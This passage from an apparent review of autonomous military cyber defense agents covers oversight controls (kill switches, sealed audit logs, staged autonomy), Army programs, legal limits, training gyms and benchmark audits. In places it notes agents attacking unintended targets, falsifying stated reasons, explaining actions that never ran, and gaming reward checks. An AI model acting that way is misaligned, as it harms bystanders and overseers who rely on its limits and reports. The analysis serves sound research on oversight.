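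When the agent hands control to an analyst, its summary of what it has done matters as much as the timing. An analyst who doesn't know that the agent planted a decoy file may waste time investigating it. The agent also needs a summary when the analyst hands control back, since it may otherwise classify the analyst's repairs as an attack.

### Auditing an agent that hides

The agent must report to its controller but also stay hidden, and delaying the audit removes part of this conflict. For high-impact agents, Kang and colleagues recommend sending records through a one-way channel to a protected store that the agent can't rewrite. On a vehicle, the store could be a small sealed device that technicians read back at base. The device sends nothing by radio, so it doesn't expose the agent. If it encrypts each record with a public key and headquarters keeps the private key, an enemy who captures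 the vehicle can't read the records.

The device should record the commands the computer actually carried out, along with the agent's reasons for them. The reasons help reveal errors in the agent's judgment, but a captured agent could falsify them. Kang and colleagues also suggest recording which versions of the model and rules were behind each command, so investigators can tell whether an update caused a mistake.

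A delayed audit can't stop any of the agent's actions during the mission, and the record is lost if the vehicle is destroyed. The audit is most useful for the next mission. A commander who finds three wrongful quarantines in the log can tighten the agent's limits before the vehicle leaves again.

### The US Army's agents in 2026

The US Army has begun to buy and build defensive agents for its large networks, but not for isolated vehicles. Lawrence (2026), in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*, described the August solicitation for Project Griffin, a pilot program. The Army wants a group of agents that read data from its network sensors and carry out defensive actions through existing security products. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the agents would respond together with a human operator "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously".

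Under the solicitation, administrators must be able to set, adjust and audit the confidence thresholds that determine how strongly the agents respond. A "master kill switch" must stop pending autonomous actions at the higher response levels within seconds, an undo function must reverse the agents' commands, and an automated audit trail must cover every action. SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026) gives firewall changes and vulnerability patching as examples of the functions involved.

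These requirements are much firmer than the architecture's, which gives humans the right to intervene when "circumstances permit". They are also easier to meet, because the Army's main networks normally have working links and people on duty. The kill switch covers only pending actions, so an agent that acts in half a second will usually have finished before anyone reaches the switch. Operators must then rely on the undo function. Reversing a firewall change is simple, but reversing a patch brings back the vulnerability. The switch is also an attractive target, because an intruder who controlled it could turn off the drastic responses across the network just before an attack.

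According to *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026), the Army chose Amazon Web Services and the technology company World Wide Technology in October, for a combined $2.6 million. That is enough for a prototype but not for wide deployment, so no one will know for some time how well the controls work.

Army Cyber Command, which runs the Army's operations in cyberspace, is also building its own agents. Its Task Force Lexington started in April 2026 with nearly a dozen people. Lawrence (2026) reported in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that the task force had "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team of agents, with roles such as network analyst. The agents first work in a sandbox. People check their work, retrain them, and gradually let them operate on the Army's real network. The command treats each agent like a newly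 trained human operator and relaxes its limits as it learns.

It is sensible to widen an agent's authority step by step rather than grant all of it on the first day. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said in October that none of the agents had strayed. He did not say how much they had done, so it is hard to tell how reassuring this is. An agent that strays on 1% of its tasks still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without straying. Each retraining also changes the agent, so a cautious commander would require it to rebuild some of its record before relaxing the limits again.

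### Where defense becomes attack

Heinl (2014), in *Artificial (intelligent) agents and active cyber defence*, examined the policy implications of armed forces and private companies using intelligent agents for active, or proactive, cyber defense. Heinl found AI useful because intelligent malware was evolving too fast for defenses with fixed responses. But proactive measures range from setting out decoys on one's own computer to breaking into the attacker's.

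The NATO group's rule that the agent may take destructive action only on its own computer keeps the agent defensive, but some of its permitted actions can still affect other computers. Kott and colleagues give the example of depositing a file with a "poison pill", but don't explain what the pill would do. If malware steals the file and the pill damages whatever computer opens it, the agent has in effect attacked a computer it never identified. That computer could be a hospital server that the enemy has hijacked to store stolen data. A file that only raises an alarm when someone opens it on the vehicle doesn't carry this risk.

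The US Army is also planning agents at the other end of the range, with little human oversight. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) uses public records to describe a program for agents that move through networks by themselves, "identifying and neutralizing" threats or targets. The tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", including on systems with no outside connection. In one example from the Army's slides, it lands on a laptop and makes copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows computer on the same network. The Army's partners chose a company's bid on October 8, 2026. According to the slides, a prototype was due around November 23, about six months after the start of work, but that date looks unlikely because the project still had no contract in mid-October.

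For *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, Biddle (2026) obtained documents sent to potential contractors. One of them describes offensive missions as the main focus, according to Stanciuc's summary of Biddle's report. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who founded a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving such systems a mandate to neutralize threats was "incredibly dangerous", because AI systems had already knowingly attacked unintended targets.

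Technically, much of this resembles the NATO agent. The NATO agent is defensive mostly because it may operate only on friendly computers, take destructive action only at home, and copy itself only in exceptional cases. Changing a few of these rules could turn one into the other. An army that wants allies to accept its defensive agents on shared networks should therefore let those allies inspect the limits and the hardware that enforces them.

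### What US policy and international law cover

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which sets policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The 2023 version does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) had already exempted autonomous systems for cyberspace operations. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), an official said the update left this exemption unchanged and pointed to other policies.

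The directive therefore probably doesn't cover a defensive agent, but it does cover the armed drone that carries it. If the agent can stop a weapon's computer or restart it with different settings, it can affect when the weapon fires. A reviewer who assessed the drone without the agent would miss part of the system that goes into combat. Keeping weapons out of the agent's reach, as Thomas and Drašar suggested in 2017, would greatly reduce this problem. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* discusses a pending update to the directive and criticizes the interchangeable use of terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The update is an opportunity to settle how the policy treats cyber agents on board weapons.

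International law has a similar gap, since diplomats at the United Nations have mostly discussed cyber operations and autonomous weapons in separate groups. NATO's cyber defense center in Tallinn ran a legal project that covered both subjects and led to the book *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, edited by Liivoja and Väljataga (2021). *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities*, a law article from the same project, opens with the designers' argument that the success of a response to an intrusion can depend on seconds.

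The law requires judgments that are hard to make in seconds. Outside armed conflict, a state may answer another state's unlawful act with countermeasures that would otherwise be illegal, but they must be proportionate and directed at the state responsible. Tracing an attack to a server in some country doesn't reveal who is using the server. In armed conflict, an attack is unlawful if it is expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers disagree about whether deleting data alone counts as an attack under this rule. An agent that only cleans its own side's computers avoids most of these questions, which is another reason for the rule about its own computer.

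Kott and colleagues suggest putting ethical and legal guidelines in the part of the architecture that lets the agent learn new goals. They are relevant there, but they shouldn't exist only there. If combat experience can change the agent's goals, it might also weaken a legal limit stored among them. The limits belong with the rules of engagement, in software that the agent can't modify.

### Allied and civilian networks

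Many of an agent's actions could affect equipment that belongs to other forces. In a NATO operation, one country's vehicle may relay messages through another's, and the two countries may have different rules of engagement. The architecture is supposed to let their agents work together, but it doesn't specify whose rules apply when one country's agent signals another's to shut down a service. The simplest answer is to treat every message from an allied agent as a request. The receiving agent decides under its own country's rules, and only that country's controller can overrule it. This may be slow when the countries disagree, but no country would have to give a foreign agent administrator rights on its vehicles.

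Military systems also use civilian satellites, telephone networks and cloud services. Kang and colleagues note that a cyber defender may harm many customers and providers at once, unlike a self-driving car, which does its harm in one place. Yazdinejad and colleagues warn that existing rules lack safeguards for defensive measures with consequences across borders, including blaming the wrong party for an attack and unintended escalation. If an agent blocks traffic from a neutral country's network, that country may see the block as a hostile act. Countries could agree in advance on a contact point and a standard message explaining automated blocks, but an agent under radio silence couldn't send the message.

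Inspecting network traffic can also raise privacy concerns. The agent is supposed to see all relevant traffic, which is of little concern on a tank, but at a base that traffic could include private messages. *Policy Issues* (Visner, 2023), a chapter of Kott's book, covers consumer privacy and constitutional protections in the United States and notes that agents may sometimes fall into a "gray zone" of policy. An agent that inspects only the addresses and patterns of civilian traffic, not its contents, would intrude less on privacy but would also detect fewer threats.

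### Who answers for the damage

A state generally remains responsible for what its armed forces do, whether a soldier or a program does it. It is harder to decide which people within the state, or among its suppliers, should answer for a mistake.

Kang and colleagues analyze imagined failures, including one in which an agent sees a server renaming thousands of files, mistakes this for ransomware and disconnects the server. The renaming was part of an approved data migration, and customers lose a service. Most of the blame goes to the organization that deployed the agent, because it hadn't told the agent about the migration. The supplier also should have tested how the agent handled such changes, and the infrastructure provider should have delivered reliable logs. The military equivalent would be a unit that made an emergency repair to a vehicle without updating the agent's information about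 it.

Kang and colleagues also propose a score for how strongly an incident points to the organization that deployed the agent:

*L* = α × (1 if the action was outside its permitted domain) + β × (1 − *P*) + γ × (1 if a required safeguard failed)

*P* is again the probability of a timely human override, and policymakers choose the weights α, β and γ. The score is meant to guide an investigation, not to calculate damages. With all the weights at 1 and every safeguard in order, it gives these results for three invented cases:

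| Case | Outside its domain? | *P* | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters agent that kept to its limits | no | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Headquarters agent that broke its limits | yes | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Agent on a jammed drone that kept to its limits | no | 0 | 1.0 |

The drone's agent did nothing wrong but scores almost as high as the headquarters agent that broke its limits. The score makes more sense as a guide to where the human decision was than as a measure of misconduct. Nobody could have corrected the drone's agent in flight, so the last human decision was to launch it with those limits, knowing that the enemy would jam the link. The people who made that decision have to justify it.

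Under Project Griffin, administrators choose the confidence thresholds, but suppliers are responsible for how accurately their agents report confidence. Suppose administrators allow isolation at 80% confidence and an agent wrongly isolates a supply system. If about 80 of every 100 actions it reported at that level were correct, the supplier described its product honestly, and the administrators accepted one error in five. If only 50 were correct, the confidence the agent reported was misleading. Investigators could tell these cases apart using a complete audit trail if somebody had also checked which alarms were real.

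If a drone never returns, its agent may leave no audit trail. Commanders can at least keep a signed record at base of who approved the agent's limits, which software version it ran, how long its authority would last, and how likely they thought it was to lose contact.

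## Training the agent in simulated networks

The people who approve an agent's limits need evidence of how it will behave, and so far most of that evidence comes from simulated networks, which researchers call gyms. An untrained agent makes too many mistakes to learn on a network that people depend on, so it trains in a gym, where it can lose thousands of times without harming anyone.

Most gyms (simulated training environments) use reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns to favor the actions that lead to a higher total reward.

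### How a defender learns

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 25 specialists to describe a typical training environment, or gym. The defender is called blue, the attacker red and the ordinary users green. At each time step, blue receives an observation, often just one bit per computer that shows whether a sensor has detected an intruder. Blue then picks an action from a fixed list, such as scanning a computer, blocking traffic or restoring a machine from a clean copy. Red usually follows a script. After a set number of steps, the episode ends and the network returns to its starting condition.

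Blue's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and it is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected value of

*G* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

where *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards still to come, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Many of these defenders learn through proximal policy optimization (PPO). This algorithm plays a batch of episodes, makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how much the policy can change at once.

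### A short episode with rewards

In an example reward scheme from Hicks and colleagues, the agent receives −2 when a computer is compromised, −1 for restoring one, and +0.1 for leaving the network alone. Suppose it receives the −2 at the end of every step for each compromised computer. Red breaks into one computer in step 2 and, if it is still there, into another in step 4. The table shows how three policies would score.

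| Step | Never intervenes | Restores after an alert | Restores the first computer at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1.9 | −1.9 | −1 |
| 3 | −1.9 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −3.9 | 0.1 | −1 |
| 5 | −3.9 | 0.1 | −1 |
| 6 | −3.9 | 0.1 | −1 |
| **Total** | **−15.4** | **−2.5** | **−6** |

With γ at 0.9, restoring the computer in step 3 gives a return of about −0.8 from that point on, while never restoring it gives −11.4. An agent that starts by acting at random has to discover this difference by trial and error, so it needs many episodes.

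The rewards also determine how cautious the agent becomes. The agent loses only 1.1 points for restoring a healthy computer (the penalty of 1 and the lost 0.1), but 10.7 for ignoring an intruder. It therefore scores highest by restoring any computer that is more than about 9% likely to be compromised. Of the computers restored at that threshold, nine in ten would be healthy. The penalty for restoring a computer is also the same for an idle laptop as for the computer that runs a vehicle's radio.

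### The CAGE challenges

The best-known contests for autonomous cyber defense agents are the CAGE challenges, run by the Technical Cooperation Program, a defense research partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The challenges all use a simulator called CybORG. According to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), the first two challenges had a single agent defend a small company network, and the third had several agents protect a network of drones.

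*Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the first winner lost an average of 8.09 points over 100 steps to an attacker that headed straight for the most important server, and 4.58 to one that wandered. The penalty for losing that server is 10 points per step, so both averages were below the penalty for a single step. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) explains that the winning team trained one policy against each attacker and a third to choose between them. A similar hierarchy from Cardiff University won the second challenge, according to the review *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023). Training a separate policy for each attacker works well when there are only two, but a real attacker may behave differently from both.

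The fourth challenge, CAGE 4, is closer to a military deployment. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a headquarters network, two deployed networks, and a contractor's network where red starts. Each deployed network has a restricted zone and an operational zone. An episode has a planning phase and then two missions, and the rules about which zones may communicate change during the episode. Five blue agents each see only their own part of the network and can send the others one byte per step. Green users sometimes fall for phishing messages and let red in. The blue team loses points when users can't work or reach a service, and when red disrupts operations.

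The leaderboard lists 14 entries. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) audited the challenge and reran the two leading defenders whose code is public, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. KEEP represents the network as a graph of connected computers, files and ports. H-MARL Expert uses a top-level controller to choose among specialized learned policies.

| Defender | Average score |
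|---|---|
| First place | −113.81 |
| Second place | −118.46 |
| H-MARL Expert (released after the challenge) | −129.53 |
| KEEP (fifth place) | −193.68 |
| No defense | −6,592.68 |

Learned defenders prevent most of the damage this attacker would do. The reason the best ones won is less clear, because none of the four teams ahead of KEEP released its code.

### What the CAGE 4 scores leave out

Small differences between scores are weak evidence that one agent is better than another. KEEP chooses partly at random among promising actions, so its average score over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. If the leading entries' scores vary as much, the 4.65-point gap between first and second place could easily be due to chance.

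Rice and colleagues also found that the simulator deducts a point for every order to restore a computer, a penalty missing from the challenge's published reward tables. The penalty accounts for 41% of KEEP's losses and about 40 of the 51 points that separated KEEP from H-MARL in the audit. Most of that gap therefore reflects how often each restored computers, not how well they protected users.

The simulator also discards any order sent to a busy agent, without an error message. Restoring a computer, for example, keeps an agent busy for five steps. If the discarded order was to restore a computer, the team still loses a point. Both defenders normally check whether an agent is free. When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL's check, its score fell from −136 to −282, although the actions carried out on the network were the same with and without the check in all 100 episodes.

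This flaw also matters for human control. Rice and colleagues wrote a scripted supervisor that always knew which computers had intruders and ordered the agents to restore them. Against a harsher attacker, the supervisor recovered 14% of H-MARL's additional losses when it sent orders immediately, but 59% when it waited until the agent was free. A controller who didn't know that orders were being discarded might conclude that supervision was nearly useless. The NATO architecture avoids this problem by having the agent answer each order with "will do" or "cannot do".

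An agent can also score well while causing a lot of unnecessary disruption. KEEP restored about 77 computers per episode, and only 46% of them had an intruder at the time. It also removed suspicious software about 103 times and was right in 24% of cases, not much better than choosing computers at random. An agent that wiped healthy machines this often would be hard to accept on a vehicle.

Both defenders did far worse when the attacker behaved differently. Rice and colleagues kept the network and the attacker's available actions the same, but had the attacker take control of computers faster and concentrate on disruption. KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116, and H-MARL's from −136 to −843. In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) likewise found that leading defenders in two simulators did much worse against an attacker that adapted to them than against the standard scripted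 attackers.

The same training method can also produce some agents that are much worse than others. Rice and colleagues repaired two faults in KEEP's training program and ran it three times from different random starting points. The resulting defenders scored −317, −219 and −190. Testers therefore need to examine the exact agent that will go into service.

### How rewards change behavior

In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) tested whether simpler rewards produce better defenders. Most gyms use dense rewards, which add up many penalties and bonuses at each step. A sparse reward is zero except in a few important situations. The researchers trained 25 agents under each set of conditions in Yawning Titan, a simple simulator, on networks of 2 to 50 computers.

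Bates and colleagues also changed how they measured success, counting the largest number of compromised computers at any point in each step. Gyms usually check the network only at the end of a step, so an attacker can take over a computer and lose it again without affecting the score. With that check, the policy that restored the first computer at every step in the example episode would score as if no break-in had happened.

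| Reward | Average number compromised | Average when attacker and defender act in random order |
|---|---|---|
| +1 if no computer is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| +1 if no computer is compromised | 2.7 | 6.9 |
| −1 per compromised computer, plus charges for actions | 6.2 | 13.2 |
| −1 per compromised computer | 6.3 | 11.8 |
| −1 only if all computers are compromised | 10.3 | 12.5 |

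The top two rewards probably work better because the agent gains nothing until the whole network is clean. Under a dense reward, it can do fairly well by confining the attacker to a few computers. The last reward fails because a defender that improves even slightly stops losing the whole network and then has nothing left to learn from.

The order of moves mattered nearly as much as the reward. In many gyms, red and blue take turns, with red going first. When the order was random, red could sometimes act twice before blue responded, and every type of defender did worse. Real attackers don't take turns, so scores from turn-based gyms are probably too high.

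The case for sparse rewards is weaker on the more realistic 13-computer CAGE 2 network. Agents that earned a point only while red was confined to the user computers had 1.29 compromised computers on average, compared with 1.41 under the standard dense reward. They also let red gain high privileges on the operational computers less often, 0.33 times per episode instead of 8.12. But red disrupted the vital server 0.28 times per episode, up from 0.03, and in the worst 5% of cases the average number of compromised computers was 3.1 instead of 2.0. Someone defending a ship's weapons or steering might well prefer the agent trained with dense rewards, despite its worse average.

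Neither sparse reward directly measures harm to users. In CAGE 2, agents trained with sparse rewards restored computers less often than those trained with the standard reward, even without a penalty for restoring, but the sparse rewards don't guarantee this behavior. A builder could set a separate limit on how long each essential service may be unavailable and reject any agent that exceeds it, whatever its score.

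### Trained policies and language models

A language model can defend a network without any training in a simulated one. Castro and colleagues compared a team of five agents running GPT-4o mini with a team running a version of KEEP that they had retrained. Both teams faced five kinds of attacker in CAGE 4.

| | Trained team | Language-model team |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | −493 | −2,547 |
| Average time per experiment | 45 seconds | 4,705 seconds |
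| Preparation | Many training episodes | Written instructions and examples |
| Explanation | None | A written reason for each action |

The trained team scored much better than the language-model team, but the comparison favored it. The researchers chose not to tell the language model how the challenge would score it, and warned it that restoring a computer would interrupt that computer's users. One language-model agent they studied closely never restored computers. Against an attacker focused on disruption, the language-model team scored worse than no defense at all. Each test covered only two episodes, and today's models are far more capable than GPT-4o mini, so the difference in scores is a poor guide to what a current model could do.

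The speed difference is more likely to last, because a language model does far more computation per decision than a small trained network. The language-model team took roughly one to two seconds per decision, which is fast enough for many of the attacks discussed earlier, although the model ran in the cloud.

The two approaches also differ in when they need computing power. A trained policy needs a lot during training but little to run. Bates and colleagues used about 1,478 processor-days for their whole study, which covered well over a thousand agents, so training one in a simple simulator can take less than a day on one processor. A language model needs little preparation but much more computing power for every decision, and five agents make 2,500 decisions in a single CAGE 4 episode.

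Written explanations are the language model's clearest advantage, but they can be wrong. Castro and colleagues found cases in which the model confused one agent's message with another's or changed the meaning of an action. They also sorted 499 of one agent's explanations into groups, and in one group of 101, the agent typically explained why it was analyzing a computer while it was still installing a decoy. As Rice and colleagues point out, the simulator discards orders sent to a busy agent, so some of these sensible explanations were for actions that never happened.

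Two projects use a language model as a teacher instead. In *Ask the Expert* (2026), the model's advice shapes the agent's rewards during training. The developers discard the model after training because calling it during an attack would be too slow and create new security risks. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), the researchers trained a small agent to imitate a model of 8 billion parameters. That model, already trained on security data, beat a baseline learned agent in a modified CAGE 2. Either method would suit a vehicle with little computing power, but the small agent may copy the teacher's mistakes and can't explain its decisions as the teacher could.

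### What makes a gym sound

A simulator can differ from a real network in how it represents computers and people, and in how it turns their activity into observations, actions and rewards. Hicks and colleagues treat these as separate gaps, because training in a perfect copy of a network can still produce a bad agent. For example, many gyms supply "magic" observations that no real sensor could provide, such as a reliable signal that a computer is compromised. An agent that depends on such a signal will fail on a real network.

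Hicks and colleagues recommend building observations from the output of real monitoring tools, giving actions realistic durations, and letting attackers and users act at any time. Simulated users should create enough ordinary traffic and harmless oddities to make detection difficult. Otherwise, the agent may learn to defend the network by shutting down legitimate activity. Developers should also train several agents from different starting points and measure which computers the attacker reached, instead of relying on the reward alone. Hicks and colleagues also favor sparse rewards, but this isn't independent support for the study by Bates and colleagues, since Bates and Hicks worked on both.

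Fixed attackers are especially misleading because an agent can learn the attacker's script instead of learning to defend. Potteiger and colleagues' retrained defenders coped better with attackers that had new abilities, but the researchers first had to teach the attackers to use those abilities. This was difficult because the standard reward barely reflects how far an attack has progressed, and the early steps of a long attack may be rewarded only much later. They therefore used a behavior tree, a diagram that breaks a task into stages, and rewarded the attacker for progress through each stage. The tree can track progress on several computers at once, so the attacker can learn to create a diversion on one while advancing on another. But people still chose the new abilities and drew the tree, so the method prepares a defender only for new attacks that people have already thought of.

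The French company Thales has built a gym, or training environment, for defense. *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) describes the gym, which uses emulation. Emulation runs real software on virtual machines and networks, whereas a simulator only calculates the effects. Simulated employees browse websites and open shared files while an intruder who already controls two computers steals data and deletes the traces. The gym can record the traffic, label it and use it to train a detector.

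So far, Hürten and colleagues have tested only such a detector, leaving agents that respond to attacks for later. On traffic like that in its training data, the detector had F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.88, depending on the data set. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The detector failed badly on traffic from a nearly identical network. The main difference was that web browsers there kept looking up an address they couldn't find, and these harmless requests made up about 90% of the traffic. A defending agent that relied on this detector would have based its decisions on bad observations, however well it had learned to respond.

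### From the gym to a real network

Learned policies often fail on a network that differs slightly from the one they trained on. Potteiger and colleagues cite *Beyond CAGE*, which found that listing the computers in a different order or changing a few connections could make a defender perform much worse. Such a policy has learned that the fourth number in its observation describes the main server, but has not learned to recognize that server in another position. Policies that represent the network as a graph handle such changes better, and Potteiger and colleagues cite one that maintained its performance on larger networks.

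Moving a policy to another simulator is harder still. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) trained an attacking agent that won 99.1% of its episodes in one simulator but only 47.4% in a similar one, even after they had translated its observations and actions by hand. Adding a neural network that made observations from the two simulators look alike narrowed the gap, but only because the agent's success rate fell to 60.5% in the original simulator; in the other, it was 45.2%. In a third simulator, which differed more from the original, the same technique raised the success rate from zero to 100% over 20 episodes. Defending agents may transfer differently, but they face the same mismatch between what they learned to observe and what a new network provides.

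Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) program has tried to move defensive agents from simulation to real equipment in stages. Hicks and colleagues describe four environments it developed. Yawning Titan is the simplest, PrimAITE is a more detailed simulator, Imaginary Yak runs on containers and virtual machines, and PalisAIDE combines virtual machines with physical hardware. One aim was to train an agent in PrimAITE and run it on PalisAIDE. According to a 2025 NATO symposium paper that Hicks and colleagues cite, this worked to some extent but took a great deal of engineering. The result shows that transfer is possible, although a test system is much more controlled than a network in combat. In the United States, DARPA's CASTLE program also set out to train defensive agents in realistic network environments.

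Rice and colleagues know of no cyber defense agent in everyday use that learned its responses through reinforcement learning. Company networks are a difficult place to start because they change constantly. A military vehicle might be easier, since its builders know every computer on board and could train the agent on an exact copy of the vehicle's network. They would have to update the copy and retest the agent after each repair or change of equipment, and a vehicle repaired in the field might have to leave before they could do so.

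## Testing prototypes on working systems and with people

An agent that wins in a simulator may still fail on real software. Toby Richer and Maxwell Standen of the Australian Department of Defence describe a test of this in a chapter of Kott's *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber Defense Agent (AICA)* (2023). They trained 21 attacking agents in the CybORG simulator until each could reliably break into a target computer. They then ran each agent ten times against virtual machines, using real penetration-testing tools. The agents succeeded in 139 of the 210 runs, or 66%. Nearly half of the agents succeeded every time, and four never did. Some failures came from errors in the simulator or in the software connecting the agents to the virtual machines, so the researchers also learned what to repair.

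### What a test has to measure

The agent exists to keep the platform doing its job, so tests should mainly measure mission performance over time. Richer and Standen argue that tests must include attacks the agent has already failed to block, because resilience is the ability to recover from them. Office staff can shut down infected computers and reinstall their software, but doing so on a military platform in combat could be disastrous.

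Testers also have to measure how often the agent does harm when there is no attack, which takes many missions without malware. If an agent completes *n* such missions without halting the platform, its true rate of false halts could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). Showing that it causes fewer than one false halt per 100 missions therefore takes about 300 such missions with no false halts.

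To test whether the agent can survive an attack, testers should use malware that tries to disable it, as the designers expect real malware to do. The testers can then record how long the agent keeps running, how long it takes to restore itself, and how the platform performs without it.

An agent's benefit also depends on whether its users leave it on. Attackers often subvert security tools, so Richer and Standen expect human defenders to shut down an agent that behaves unreliably or inexplicably. Suppose an agent raises the share of a mission's value that survives an attack from 60% to 90%, but crews switch it off in three missions out of ten. The average share that survives is then only 81%. Testers could have the agent propose some actions known to be correct and some known to be wrong, and record how often crews reject each kind. This would be a better test than asking crews how much they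 trust the agent, which doesn't reveal whether their trust is justified.

### Resilience as the area under a curve

A common way to measure resilience is to plot how well the system works over time and take the area under the curve. Kott, Weisman and Vandekerckhove (2023), in *Mathematical Modeling of Cyber Resilience*, define functionality, *F*(*t*), as the rate at which the platform is accomplishing its mission at time *t*. If *F*ₙ is the normal rate and the mission lasts for a time *T*, the measure is

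*R* = (1/*T*) ∫ *F*(*t*)/*F*ₙ d*t*, taken from 0 to *T*

This is the average functionality divided by the normal level. The table shows the ratio for an invented 60-minute mission in which an attack at minute 10 cuts performance to 40%, and for a mission that the agent interrupts although there is no attack.

| What happens | Minutes of normal performance lost | Mission value kept |
|---|---|---|
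| Attack, with recovery at minute 20 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 90% |
| Attack, with recovery at minute 50 | 40 × 0.6 = 24 | 60% |
| No attack, but the agent needlessly halts the platform for 5 minutes | 5 × 1 = 5 | 92% |

The needless halt harms the mission almost as much as an attack that the agent handles well. Suppose the platform recovers from an attack at minute 20 with the agent and at minute 50 without it, but the agent causes one such halt in every mission without an attack. The agent is worth having only if more than about 22% of missions come under attack. A test made up entirely of attacks would not measure the harm from needless halts.

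The average also does not show how the loss occurred. Six minutes of complete failure would give the same 90% average as ten minutes at 40%, but a drone that loses its steering for six minutes will probably crash. Testers should therefore report the lowest level of each vital function alongside the average.

Ligo and colleagues also point out that a mission may need one function in its first half and another in its second, so the harm depends on which function the attacker disables and when. They add that the measure mixes the system's resilience with the strength of the attack, so a vehicle's score falls if it faces a longer attack the next day, even though the vehicle hasn't changed. They suggest plotting functionality against the attacker's cumulative effort instead of time, so that testers could compare two systems after the same amount of effort. But nobody has settled how to measure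 that effort, and the score would be undefined without an attack, so testers would need a separate measure for false alarms.

To combine scores for a mission with several objectives, the Army researchers use the root mean square, which squares the scores, averages them and takes the square root. With this method, a mission can score fairly high despite failing one objective completely. If a vehicle moves normally for the whole mission but its radio never works, the scores are 1 and 0, and the combined score is √(1/2), or about 71%. A plain average would give 50%, and even that may be too high for a vehicle that has to both move and communicate.

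### Experiments on a military vehicle

The US Army Research Laboratory applied the measure to a simulated vehicle. In *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience*, Ellis, Parker and colleagues (2023) used a game engine to model a light military truck on a 151-kilometer course with roads, hills and open ground. The model exchanged messages with a Toyota testbed containing real electronic control units, the small computers that run a vehicle's engine and other parts. A laptop between the two could inspect, change or block the messages. It also simulated parts the testbed lacked, including the controller of the engine's cooling fan.

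The attack kept the fan from switching off. The fan uses about 50 horsepower, which left the wheels with roughly a quarter less torque. Defensive software monitored the engine coolant's temperature. When it detected an anomaly, it waited to rule out a brief one, then reinstalled the controller's firmware, which took the controller offline for 20 seconds.

The researchers fitted the results to an equation from the companion paper by Kott, Weisman and Vandekerckhove:

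d*F*/d*t* = *B*(*F*ₙ − *F*) − *MF*

Here *M* is the impact of the malware and *B* is the impact of the "bonware", the physical and software features that help the vehicle resist and recover. The malware removes a share of the remaining functionality each second, and the bonware restores a share of what is missing. If both keep working, functionality settles at *B*/(*M* + *B*) of its normal level. In these experiments the bonware was assumed to end the malware's effect, so the two never acted at once. Each run lasted 800 seconds.

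| | Earlier attack | Later attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack starts | 283 s | 619 s |
| Effect on fuel efficiency begins | 307 s | 669 s |
| Recovery begins, according to the fitted model | 408 s | 774 s |
| Fuel efficiency lost while the attack had an effect | 10.76% | 11.42% |
| Malware impact, *M* | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Bonware impact, *B* | 0.048 | 0.046 |

In the run with the earlier attack, these values imply that functionality fell to about 45% of normal and that, once recovery began, the shortfall halved every 14 seconds. The total loss was equivalent to about 43 seconds of normal performance. That is about 5% of an 800-second run but 1% of an hour-long mission, so testers need to set the same measurement period before they compare two agents.

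In the model, the loss would have been about 16 seconds instead of 43 if recovery had begun 50 seconds sooner. But a shorter wait would lead to more false alarms, for example when a long climb heats the engine, and each one would take the fan controller offline for 20 seconds.

Separating *M* from *B* helps solve the problem that Ligo and colleagues identified, because a stronger attack should raise *M* and leave *B* unchanged. These runs can't confirm this, since both used the same attack and defense. The similar values show only that the measurement is repeatable.

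The experiment tested the measuring method more than it tested an autonomous agent. The researchers used no real malware, simulating both the effects of an attack and the controller under attack. The defense followed a fixed rule, and nothing resisted the reinstallation or attacked the defensive software. Ellis and colleagues planned similar experiments on a real military vehicle to check their results.

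The setup's main strength is that it runs automatically. Estimating false halts requires 300 clean missions, which the setup could complete in under three days at 800 seconds each. No exercise with human teams could supply nearly as many missions.

### AICAproto21

An international consortium spent 2021 building AICAproto21, the first prototype of the NATO group's architecture. *Case Study A* (Blakely, Horsthemke and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a framework for other researchers to extend. To finish in a reasonable time, the consortium assembled it from common open-source programs, each in its own container, and gave it one simple attack to handle.

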